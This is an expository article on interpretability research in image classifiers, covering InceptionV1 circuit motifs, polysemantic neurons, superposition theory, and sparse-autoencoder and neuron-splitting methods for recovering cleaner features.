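Direct pooling can't distinguish a head from a jumble that weakly matches both directions. Mutual inhibition removes the response to the jumble, because it requires the evidence to favour one direction. Olah and colleagues say the circuit has some properties of exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The circuit is less strict than exclusive-or, because eyes, fur and snouts also influence the later head detectors by more direct routes.

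Position matters throughout the circuit. Units for a head with a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side. The pooled units have positive weights that extend from the centre in one direction for left-facing heads and in the other for right-facing heads, so that the snout is at the same point in both cases. The essay describes a plan to test this account by editing the weights, but reports no such test.

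### Wiring patterns that recur

These circuits detect very different things, but they rely on a few operations.

| Operation | Pattern in the weights | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange in space | Positive weights where each part should be | Texture changes along a vertical line in unit 345; curves around a circle |
| Pool over cases | Similar positive weights on alternative versions | Fine texture on either side; heads facing either way |
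| Inhibit the alternative | Negative weights on a competing pattern | Opposite curves; heads facing the other way |

Olah and colleagues call recurring patterns like these circuit motifs, a term from systems biology. The first they identified was the use of negative weights to make a unit more specialised. Motifs can save work, because a pattern understood in one circuit can be looked for in others. For example, some units that respond to a person beside an animal have the same layout as a high-low frequency detector. Human detectors excite such a unit on one side and inhibit it on the other. Other units, mainly dog detectors, inhibit it on the human side.

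Arranging parts and pooling cases both use positive weights, so the signs of the weights do not always distinguish them. For example, a unit might have a weight of 1 on each of four curve detectors placed around a ring, each with an activation of 0 or 1. With a bias of −3.5, the unit responds only if all four curves are present, which makes it a circle detector. With a bias of −0.5, any one curve is enough, and the unit computes a union. The case for a union is stronger for unit 345, because a texture can't be finer on the left and finer on the right at the same position, so a unit that required both detectors to be active there would never respond.

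Negative weights are harder to interpret. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) point out that training has no reason to push a unit's value far below zero, because the ReLU discards the difference. Inhibition matters for images that would otherwise activate the unit, so they searched for images that strongly excite and strongly inhibit a unit at once. For mixed3b unit 379, the curve detector discussed earlier, some of these images have a matching curve in one place and an inhibitory curve in another, which fits the idea of inhibiting the alternative. In others, the excitation and inhibition come from the same place, which is harder to explain.

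Superposition, the storage of more features than there are units by giving them overlapping directions, could explain some of the harder cases. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to output the absolute values of six independent inputs, which takes twelve hidden units to do exactly. With twelve hidden units, each input affected only its own output. With fewer, an input also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, and the inhibition kept those outputs from activating. The negative weights in such a network cancel interference caused by having too few hidden units, and they are not evidence of which patterns are real alternatives.

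The team could not separate the two kinds of inhibition in InceptionV1, but it found signs of interference in the deeper layers. For 20 randomly chosen units in a layer, the images that most activated each unit were almost all different. But in deeper layers, different units increasingly shared the images that produced the most combined excitation and inhibition, as one would expect if many features overlapped. "Inhibit the alternative" is therefore a safer reading for the curves in mixed3b than for a typical unit in a late layer. Interference would also be less likely to produce the mirrored weights in the dog-head pathways. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a similar obstacle to reading weights in language models.

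### What the weights show about purpose

The weights show directly that high-low frequency detectors excite unit 345 from positions along a vertical line. Calling unit 345 a boundary detector also depends on visualisations and photographs. The claim that the earlier detectors exist for boundary detection is stronger still, and the Circuits group made it cautiously, writing that boundary detectors seem to be the "goal" of the high-low frequency detectors.

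A good argument supports part of the claim. Training changes a mixed3a unit's weights only through that unit's effect on later layers, so a feature can reduce the network's error only if later layers use it. The largest connections from the high-low frequency detectors lead disproportionately to boundary units. Entezari and Bair independently suggested that AlexNet's blur-contrast units may have a similar role, helping to divide an image into its parts. But the detectors have several uses, and we can't tell from this argument which of them mattered most during training.

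Some responses may have no purpose of their own. Curve detectors respond slightly to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. *Curve Detectors* considers several explanations, including wheel spokes, the marks around a clock face and fur. The response could also be a side effect of a convenient way to wire a curve detector, and the paper doesn't clearly favour any explanation.

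A unit's name can also be a poor guide to its use. Later layers often seem to use the triangle detectors in mixed3a to detect several edges at once or, together with many other units, to detect outlines that bulge outwards. Mixed4a unit 406 looks like an upward-facing curve detector that also responds at two other angles for no obvious reason. Photographs show that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

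Weights are still better evidence that a network uses information than the presence of that information in a layer. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a layer's activations, to find boundaries at each layer of a vision transformer. The probe's average precision rose from 0.46 before the first block of layers to 0.82 after the third. Boundaries therefore became easier to read out. The result doesn't show which units make this possible or whether later layers use the information. For InceptionV1, the weights identify the connections to test. If the high-low frequency detectors are mainly used for boundary detection, cutting their connections to the boundary units should reduce the network's accuracy more than cutting their other connections to mixed3b.

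## Polysemantic neurons and superposition

To understand the circuits described so far, we need to know what each unit responds to. This is hard to tell when the photographs that activate a unit most strongly seem to have little in common, which can happen for three reasons.

A unit that responds to images that look different may be detecting one abstract property they share, such as the change from fine to coarse texture that high-low frequency detectors respond to. It may instead pool related cases, as the dog-head units do for heads facing left and right. Or it may be polysemantic and respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues call a unit "pure" if it responds to one thing and "multifaceted" if it responds to several, so a polysemantic unit is a multifaceted one whose cases are unrelated. Neuroscientists usually call polysemanticity "mixed selectivity", according to *Interpreting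 Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022).

### Telling the three apart

A reasonable way to test whether a unit detects a single property is to group the photographs that activate it most strongly, guess what the groups might share, and make artificial images that have that property and little else. High-low frequency detectors pass this test because they respond to images that contain two textures and no objects. If no shared property activates the unit by itself, but each group of photographs does, the unit probably responds to several different features.

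The units that a neuron feeds can help show whether the cases it responds to belong together. Later layers can use a left-facing and a right-facing dog head in the same way, since both are evidence for a dog. If a polysemantic unit responds to both cats and cars, later layers have to combine it with other units to distinguish them. The incoming weights are less helpful, because units that pool related cases and polysemantic units both have positive weights on several alternatives.

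*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts a neuron as polysemantic only if two distinct concepts activate it strongly and changing those activations affects the network's behaviour for both. Under this causal condition, a second response that later layers do not use does not make a neuron polysemantic.

It is easy to overlook a property shared by the images that activate a neuron. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) describes a neuron that appeared to detect bullrings but turned out to respond to fields in general. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two neurons that Dreyer and colleagues found in the image network ResNet-50. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, the other to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Clocks and combination locks both have round dials with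 marks around the edge, so they may count as one meaning, but it is harder to see what the birds have in common with them. Language models have a similar problem. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that some apparent mixing occurs because one written word has several senses.

There may be no sharp line between a neuron with one meaning and a neuron with several. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that a broader concept can sometimes cover both of a neuron's apparent meanings. Almost any two things have something in common, so it is worth testing the proposed concept on artificial images.

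### Unit 4e:55

The standard example of a polysemantic unit in InceptionV1 is unit 55 in the layer mixed4e, usually written 4e:55. It responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualisation suggests that it detects these as distinct features rather than as a general face-like layout that a cat might share with a car's headlights and grille. The optimised images contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Detecting a face-like layout would not require the whiskers or the shine, and would not explain the legs.

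Two of the three meanings involve cats, so the unit may pool related cases as well as mixing in an unrelated one. It is also unclear how much the groups of images reflect the network's own organisation. In a language-model experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, the top examples for random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons, according to the theory survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026).

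### A car detector spread over dog units

Stronger evidence that the network mixes unrelated features comes from a circuit that starts with a clean car detector. This unit, in mixed4c, responds to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature across several units that seem mainly to detect other things, particularly dogs, rather than having a better car detector.

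The mixed4c unit carried a clean car signal, which the network then combined with dog signals. The mixing is therefore unlikely to be a by-product of inputs in which cars and dogs were already entangled. Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". They called the arrangement superposition and suggested that it saves units for more important tasks. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

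The circuit is good evidence that the inputs weren't entangled, but it doesn't prove that mixing cars and dogs is useful. Training could have put them in the same units by chance.

### Storing more features than units

Superposition relies on a geometric fact. A layer with $m$ units has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, but for far more directions that are nearly at right angles. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and a direction $\mathbf w_i$ of length 1, the layer's activations are

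$$\mathbf h=\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf w_i$$

A later unit can estimate feature $i$ by weighting the activations according to that feature's direction:

$$\mathbf w_i\cdot\mathbf h=f_i+\sum_{j\neq i}f_j\,(\mathbf w_i\cdot\mathbf w_j)$$

The second term is interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with $\mathbf w_i$. Two random directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt m$, or 0.045 in a layer of 500 units. If ten other features are active at full strength, their random overlaps add up to an error of about 0.14. If a hundred are active, the error is about 0.45, which is large enough to hide a real feature. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning only a few are active in any one image.

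Shi and colleagues give an example with three features in two units, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$\mathbf w_1=(1,\,0),\qquad \mathbf w_2=\Big(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big),\qquad \mathbf w_3=\Big(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big)$$

Each pair of directions has an overlap of −0.5. The table shows what three later units would read from the two shared ones.

| Features present | Two shared units | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
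|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 only | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, all the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it, so the reading is exact. When two are present, they weaken each other. Three cancel completely, so no later layer could distinguish an image with all three from an image with none.

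The errors are small if the features rarely occur together. Suppose each feature is present independently with probability $p$. The network could give two of the features their own units and always treat the third as absent, which gives an average squared error of $p$. Sharing the units gives an average squared error of $1.5p^2+1.5p^3$ with the ReLU, and $1.5p+1.5p^2$ without it.

| Chance of each feature | Third feature ignored | Shared, with ReLU | Shared, without ReLU |
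|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.00015 | 0.015 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.017 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.13 |

For features that appear in 1% of images, sharing reduces the error by a factor of more than 60. This requires the ReLU. Without it, every appearance of one feature would disturb the readings of the other two, and ignoring a feature would work better. When features appear in 50% of images, they occur together so often that sharing doesn't help even with the ReLU.

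The shared units in this example can have negative values, but InceptionV1's units can't. A hypothetical version of the car circuit avoids this problem. Suppose four units each respond to a different dog feature with an activation of 1, and a car activates all four at 0.5. A later car unit with a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −1.5 has an activation of 0.5 for a car and 0 for a single dog feature. A later unit for one of the dog features has an activation of 0 for a car if its weights are 1 on the unit that detects that feature and −⅓ on each of the other three. The four units can then represent five features. But two dog features together also give the car unit an activation of 0.5, so the arrangement would work badly for features that often appear in the same picture, such as a snout and an ear.

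### The toy models of 2022

The essay on the car circuit introduced superposition as an observation and a guess. The theory comes mainly from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who produced the effect in networks small enough to understand completely. In one experiment, a network had to squeeze five features into two hidden values and then reconstruct all five:

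$$\hat{\mathbf x}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}W\mathbf x+\mathbf b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction the network learns for one feature. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a positive overlap of about 0.31, so the ReLU alone does not remove all the interference. A negative bias can suppress what remains, but it also weakens the real signals.

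The theory of superposition also helps explain why some units respond to a single feature while others are polysemantic. Because the ReLU acts on each unit separately, features tend to align with single units, but having too many features works against this alignment. Both kinds of unit formed in the toy models, though Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

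### What later work has changed

More recent research supports the basic mechanism but has narrowed some of the claims built on it. Shi and colleagues define superposition by how much feature directions overlap and whether the features can still be read back, rather than by how neurons respond. Under this definition, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, suppose two neurons each respond to a different feature, with the feature directions at right angles. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the features still don't interfere, and reversing the rotation separates them perfectly.

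The tidy shapes in the toy models also depend on features occurring independently. Shi and colleagues report that Prieto and colleagues (2026) found that correlated features formed clusters and rings, and that their overlap sometimes helped the network reconstruct them. This could matter for vision, because eyes, fur and snouts regularly occur together.

Researchers have also reassessed the evidence on whether networks compute with shared neurons as well as store features in them. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and dropped the others, and this looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the task also contained a linear mixing of the features, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

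Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the corrected task with a loss that penalises large errors more heavily. This time, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. A small network can therefore learn shared computation, but whether it does depends on the training objective.

The evidence from realistic vision networks is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that make tiny changes to an image so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. In simple networks, the most effective attacks exploited the overlap between classes, and the attacks stopped working once every class had its own dimension. In vision transformers, attacks matched the pattern of overlap more closely when the researchers narrowed the layer before the classifier. This fits the theory, but it concerns the final classes, whose directions are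 known from the weights, rather than the unknown features of a middle layer.

Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Shi and colleagues say that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained network comes from each possible cause.

### Polysemanticity by chance

One alternative cause is the network's random initial weights. *Incidental polysemanticity* argues that neurons can become polysemantic even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Before training, some neuron will happen to match a given feature slightly better than the others. Training strengthens the match, and if there is pressure to keep activations sparse, that neuron becomes the only one representing the feature. Sometimes the same neuron starts as the best match for two unrelated features and ends up representing both.

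With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, the chance that two particular features have the same best neuron is $1/m$. The expected number of such collisions is therefore

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}$$

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features should collide on the same neuron. In the toy network used in the argument, roughly half of these collisions last. If the two features have weights of opposite sign on the neuron, the output ReLU prevents them from interfering, so training doesn't separate them. If the signs are the same, the features interfere and at least one has to move to another neuron. Across networks trained at a range of widths, the number of polysemantic neurons followed this prediction.

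Two properties of the toy network make it unusually easy for features to share a neuron. Every training example contains exactly one feature, so two features that share a neuron never appear together. One critic predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features did appear together. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that they should test the prediction. The network also has an explicit penalty on activations, which is uncommon in modern training. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a published version of the work, Lecomte reports that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect.

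The car circuit fits superposition better than this account, because each feature in the toy network ends up represented by a single neuron, whereas InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over several. It is harder to tell which account fits 4e:55, because the unit's responses alone would look much the same under either.

The way to remove the mixing depends on its cause. Superposition should disappear once a network has as many neurons as features, but chance collisions continue until the number of neurons is roughly the square of the number of features. However, a chance collision may be fixable without a larger network. The researchers suggest duplicating the neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to each copy and training briefly, in the hope that each copy keeps one of the features.

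### One weight and 25 possible connections

Polysemantic units make circuits hard to read, whatever causes the polysemanticity. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that can't be considered separately. The weight has the same effect whichever meaning activated the first unit.

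Suppose an earlier unit responds to snouts and wheels, and a later one to dogs and trucks. A positive weight between them correctly makes a snout count as evidence for a dog and a wheel as evidence for a truck, but it also makes a snout count as evidence for a truck. Other units then need negative weights to cancel that effect, as in the small networks that Hamblin and colleagues trained.

The connections between features are still there, but they no longer correspond to single weights. If feature $a$ has direction $\mathbf w_a$ in the earlier layer and a later feature $b$ has direction $\mathbf r_b$, the strength of the connection, ignoring the ReLU, is

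$$c_{ab}=\sum_{i,j}(\mathbf w_a)_i\,W_{ij}\,(\mathbf r_b)_j$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$. If both features line up with single units, only one term remains and the weight can be read directly. If each feature is spread over ten units, the sum has 100 terms. Calculating it requires the directions, and finding those is the purpose of sparse autoencoders.

This is one reason the best-understood circuits are in the early layers. Researchers could sort the high-low frequency detectors and their inputs by what activates them before examining the weights. That first step would not work for a circuit made mostly of units like 4e:55.

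### How common polysemantic units are

Estimates of how many neurons are polysemantic vary widely with the method. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 neurons in an image classifier, along with computer-generated descriptions of what activated each one. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

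That study looked only at strong activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) included weaker ones and found that about 85% of neurons responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range, while about 15% stayed specialised throughout. The 85% figure probably overstates the problem, because many of the descriptions for weak activations were lists of colours, such as "black or blue or grey", which could reflect a lack of preference more than several distinct meanings.

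Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to measure polysemanticity automatically in ResNet-50. They scored each unit by how clearly the 50 image patches that most activated it fell into separate groups with different meanings. Scores were clearly higher in the last stage of the network than in the one before. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) similarly counts a neuron as polysemantic if subsets of its example images point in different semantic directions.

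There are two reasons to doubt that result. Part of the score compares how the patches group before and after a random rotation, but a rotation leaves the distances between patches unchanged, so the comparison can't show what chance would produce. Also, when the researchers replaced a unit's most activating patch with one from its other group, the activation fell significantly. A unit that really had both meanings should have responded well to either patch.

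### Whether larger networks have cleaner units

Elhage and colleagues tentatively define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. On that definition, larger networks might have fewer polysemantic units. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) looked for a related effect in nine networks. They showed people images that strongly or weakly activated a unit, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. They collected more than 130,000 responses across 767 units.

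People chose correctly about 80% of the time when the examples were real photographs. None of the other eight networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, the oldest, although the largest had 13 times as many parameters and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Accuracy dropped sharply in two networks when the new images were only slightly less extreme, so people had a limited understanding of the units even where they did well.

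The test does not measure polysemanticity directly, and people can beat chance on it without seeing strongly activating examples. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated it with those examples replaced by images from the middle of the range, which should have made people guess. They were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, probably because they ruled out the image that looked like the weak examples. Relative to these baselines, the transformer scored higher than ResNet-50, reversing the original order.

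Colin and colleagues therefore used a different test. After separating mixed features with sparse autoencoders, they asked people to click on the part of a new image where they expected a feature to respond. A standard supervised transformer scored 86, while four models of similar size with newer, broader training scored between 71 and 80. A smaller supervised transformer scored 80, so the larger supervised model was easier to interpret. Size may help in some cases, but the kind of training also seems to matter, and separating the features did not remove the difference between models.

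## Splitting mixed neurons into cleaner features

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for directions in a layer that each represent one feature, even where the layer's units are polysemantic. Another approach keeps the unit and separates its responses by which earlier units caused them. Both have produced encouraging examples in image networks, but there are some doubts about what the resulting features are.

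### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite a list $\mathbf x$ of the activations of a layer's units at one position in an image. It computes

$$f_i(\mathbf x)=\max(0,\;\mathbf e_i\cdot\mathbf x+c_i),\qquad \mathbf x\approx\mathbf b+\sum_i f_i(\mathbf x)\,\mathbf d_i$$

Each $\mathbf d_i$ is a learned direction, $f_i(\mathbf x)$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active, and $\mathbf b$ is a constant. The weights $\mathbf e_i$ and $c_i$ determine when the feature responds. Together, the directions form a dictionary, and the expansion factor is the number of directions divided by the number of units. With an expansion factor of 8, the 96 units in mixed3b's 5×5 branch get 768 directions.

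Training minimises the loss

$$L=\|\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf x)\,\|\mathbf d_i\|$$

where $\hat{\mathbf x}$ is the rewritten activation. The first term measures how far the copy is from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, which charges for each active feature in proportion to its strength, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. The penalty includes the length of $\mathbf d_i$ because the autoencoder could otherwise halve every $f_i$, double every direction and reduce the penalty without changing anything.

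For example, suppose one unit responds at 0.8 to both cat faces and car fronts, another at 0.6 to cats only, and a third at 0.6 to cars only. The table gives the penalty for two possible dictionaries, before multiplying by $\lambda$.

| Image | Activations | One direction per unit | One direction per meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1.4 | 1 |
| Car | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 1.4 | 1 |
| Both | (1.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 2.8 | 2 |

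Both dictionaries reproduce the activations exactly, so only the penalty distinguishes them. The penalty is lower for the dictionary with the directions (0.8, 0.6, 0) for cats and (0.8, 0, 0.6) for cars, although neither direction lines up with a single unit.

The penalty also makes feature activations too small. If a single feature of strength 1 is present and the autoencoder gives it activation $f$, the loss is $(1-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is lowest at $f=1-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.2$, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1. A k-sparse autoencoder avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest activations.

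### Dictionaries for InceptionV1's early layers

Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied this method to the five layers that the Circuits group had sorted by hand. Gorton trained a separate autoencoder for each layer, with an expansion factor of 2 for conv2d0, 4 for conv2d1 and conv2d2, and 8 for mixed3a and mixed3b. The training data were activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, up to 5 billion in total. Most positions, such as plain backgrounds, produce only small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with large ones more often. In the mixed layers, Gorton saved computation by covering only the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b.

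Gorton interpreted the features using feature visualisation and photographs that activated each feature at ten levels, up to its maximum. Including weaker responses makes it harder to mistake a mixed feature for a clean one.

In conv2d1, one feature responds fairly cleanly to brightness gradients. Its largest contributor is unit 44, which the Circuits group could not categorise. The autoencoder splits this unit into features for brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. Someone searching the individual units for a brightness-gradient detector would have missed this feature.

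The boundary unit mixed3b 376, which responds more strongly when one side is fur, is a milder case. Its general boundary feature and its fur-specific feature have the same orientation, so combining the two may produce this stronger response.

The curve results are the easiest to check, because *Curve Detectors* had already measured how the curve units respond to artificially drawn curves. Gorton repeated those measurements on the features, using curves of many angles and radii. Some features closely match known units, and others fill several gaps by responding to angles that no unit in the family responds to.

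These new features may not all be separate things that the network detects. If the curve family is one continuous feature, as Fel and colleagues argued, an autoencoder could divide it into as many pieces as its dictionary allows. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points around a circle and found that larger dictionaries covered it with more directions, each active on a shorter arc. In a simulation where adding directions to a continuous feature kept reducing the loss, a dictionary of 100 million directions captured only 3 million features, because most of the directions went to that one feature.

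When the points also varied in distance from the centre, as activations do when a feature can be strong or weak, the autoencoders stopped at about two directions per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider this version more realistic. But when they trained a dictionary of 7,680 directions on mixed3b, a meaningful fraction of the directions were nearly identical to another one. This could mean that the dictionary was dividing up continuous features, or only that it contained duplicates. The penalty does little to prevent duplicates, since two copies at 0.5 are penalised as much as one at 1. The features Gorton found in the gaps are therefore good evidence that the layer represents curves at those angles, but they don't give a reliable count of its curve features.

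### The double-curve unit

Unit 359 in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations, which made it a likely case of superposition. Its three main features in Gorton's dictionary are a curve in one orientation, a curve in the other, and a double curve that responds to both. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, while the maximum activations of the two single-curve features increased.

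The cat-and-car example suggests a reason. A direction for the shared unit alone responds to both meanings, so representing either one requires a second direction. A higher penalty discourages using that second direction. If something similar happens here, the double curve is left over from an incomplete separation. The experiment supports this explanation, but it also shows that the features in a dictionary depend partly on the penalty the researcher chooses.

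Gorton presented these results as examples and thought they reflected a wider trend, but did not test this systematically. Gorton also did not report what share of polysemantic units split cleanly, or how much of each layer's activity the dictionaries reproduce. It's fair to conclude that the method can find clean features in this network that can't be seen by looking at individual units, but not that it usually does.

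### Features spread across branches

In a later autoencoder, trained on the whole of mixed3b, many features were spread across branches. Gorton had expected each feature to stay within one branch, since a branch with a larger window than a feature needs would waste computation. The features most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had about 80% of their positive weight there, while some features had almost none there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, which fits the earlier finding that all the layer's curve units are in that branch.

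This is cross-branch superposition, so an autoencoder trained on one branch can miss features or recover only part of them. Gorton's original examples remain valid, but they do not cover everything in those layers. Early results for mixed4e looked similar to those for mixed3b. In mixed5b, only a small fraction of features were very concentrated in the 5×5 branch.

Bozoukov therefore trained k-sparse autoencoders on whole layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e, with 32 features active at a time and an expansion factor of 16. Ordinary autoencoders often waste part of their dictionary on features that never activate. In one language-model dictionary that Bozoukov cites, only 12 million of 34 million features were in use. To reduce this waste, Bozoukov also made each feature use the same weights to detect its pattern and to reconstruct the activation.

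In mixed4b, features concentrated in the 5×5 branch often respond to animals in a particular pose or position, while those in mixed4d and mixed4e are more specific to species. Bozoukov also traced a small circuit in which features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b lead to an animal-face feature in mixed4c. That feature then leads to features for fluffy white dogs and dog legs in mixed4d. The start of this circuit resembles the union over cases that Olah and colleagues found in the dog-head units.

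The claim that these features specialise by branch is less well supported. The mixed4c feature in the circuit has about 40% of its norm (vector length) in the 5×5 branch, which contains 64 of the layer's 512 units. If that figure is a ratio of lengths, it is only slightly higher than the $\sqrt{64/512}$, or about 35%, expected for a feature spread evenly over the layer.

### Splitting a neuron by the circuits that drive it

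A unit that responds to both cats and cars presumably gets its input from different earlier units in each case. Suppose it has a weight of 1 on each of four units that detect fur, whiskers, chrome and headlights. A cat contributes (2, 1, 0, 0) through these inputs and a car contributes (0, 0, 1, 2). The total is 3 both times, so the unit's activation does not distinguish cats from cars, but the contributions do not overlap.

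Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, built a method on this idea. For a neuron $k$, they take the 100 images that activate it most and calculate how much each neuron $i$ in the previous layer contributed:

$$R_i=a_i\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_i}$$

They then sort the images into clusters with similar contributions and treat each cluster as a "virtual" neuron, without changing the network. They assign each new image to the virtual neuron whose contributions are closest to its own.

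The team applied this to the second-to-last layer of three ResNet networks. In ResNet-50, the method split one neuron into features for printed letters and for orcas, and another into features for badgers and for the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. The team checked the results with CLIP, a separate model that places similar images close together. By this measure, clustering the contributions separated the images better than clustering the activations of the whole layer, which also reflect things in the photograph that don't affect the neuron. Splitting made the images in each group at least somewhat more alike for most of the 2,048 neurons in that layer of ResNet-50. The improvement was much larger for a few hundred, which are probably the clearest cases of polysemanticity.

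That measure has a weakness with neurons that detect abstract properties. For example, one neuron that seems to detect triangular shapes responds to both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP puts the windmills and the dogs in separate groups, so a method that matched CLIP perfectly would split some neurons that have a single abstract meaning.

Using contributions to split neurons can also cause the opposite error, dividing units that are not polysemantic. This method would probably split InceptionV1's pooled dog-head units by head direction, because each direction has its own pathway.

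### Rewiring the network

Virtual neurons are only a way of sorting images, so researchers can't apply feature visualisation to them directly. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) change the network's wiring instead. They look for channels that matter for two ImageNet classes and compare the average contributions from the previous layer for each class. They treat a channel as polysemantic if the cosine similarity between the two averages is below 0.5.

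They then divide its incoming weights into those mainly used for the first class ($\mathbf w_1$), those mainly used for the second ($\mathbf w_2$) and the rest ($\mathbf w_s$). Three new channels replace the original, and their weights satisfy

$$(\mathbf w_1+\mathbf w_s)+(\mathbf w_2+\mathbf w_s)-\mathbf w_s=\mathbf w_1+\mathbf w_2+\mathbf w_s$$

The first two channels each keep the shared weights and drop the weights for the other class. The third subtracts the shared part, which would otherwise count twice, so the network's output stays the same.

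Channel 1660 of ResNet-50 responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, whose contributions have a similarity of 0.47. After the channel was split, feature visualisation showed the two patterns more separately, although traces of cauliflower remained in the clock channel. For all the polysemantic channels that the team found in the second-to-last layer, it also measured the new channels' average activations as percentages of the original channel's.

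| Images | First new channel | Second new channel | Shared channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114 | −9 | 0 |
| Second class | −21 | 125 | 0 |

The separation is strong, but the method needs class labels. Hesse and colleagues expect it to work better in later layers, where concepts correspond more closely to classes. It would not help with a unit like conv2d1 44, which responds to brightness gradients and colour contrasts that occur in every class.

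*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for labels. Its method clusters the contributions behind a unit's strongest activations and determines the number of clusters from the data. It assigns each incoming weight to the cluster or clusters that clearly use it most, or divides the weight equally among all the clusters if none stands out. The new subunits' weights always add up to the original weights, so adding the subunits' outputs before any nonlinearity gives the original value.

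The team compared this with several kinds of dictionary on DINOv2, a vision transformer. In the table, coherence is the similarity between the images that most activate a feature, as measured by DINOv2 itself. Accuracy is how often images are classified correctly from the rewritten activations.

| Method | Coherence | Accuracy (%) | Variance reproduced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 84.3 | 100 |
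| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 77.6 | 47.8 |
| k-sparse (TopK) | 47.6 | 82.2 | 88.6 |
| Matryoshka | 52.1 | 82.1 | 88.7 |
| Archetypal | 51.6 | 81.3 | 84.8 |
| Matching pursuit | 56.9 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 84.3 | 100 |

The newer dictionaries each change the training. Matryoshka autoencoders contain smaller dictionaries that must each work on their own, archetypal ones keep their directions close to real activations, and matching pursuit chooses features one at a time. All of them produced more coherent features than the original units, while the ordinary autoencoder did worse. Gorton's dictionaries are also ordinary autoencoders, but the network and training settings were different, so this result is only weak evidence about them.

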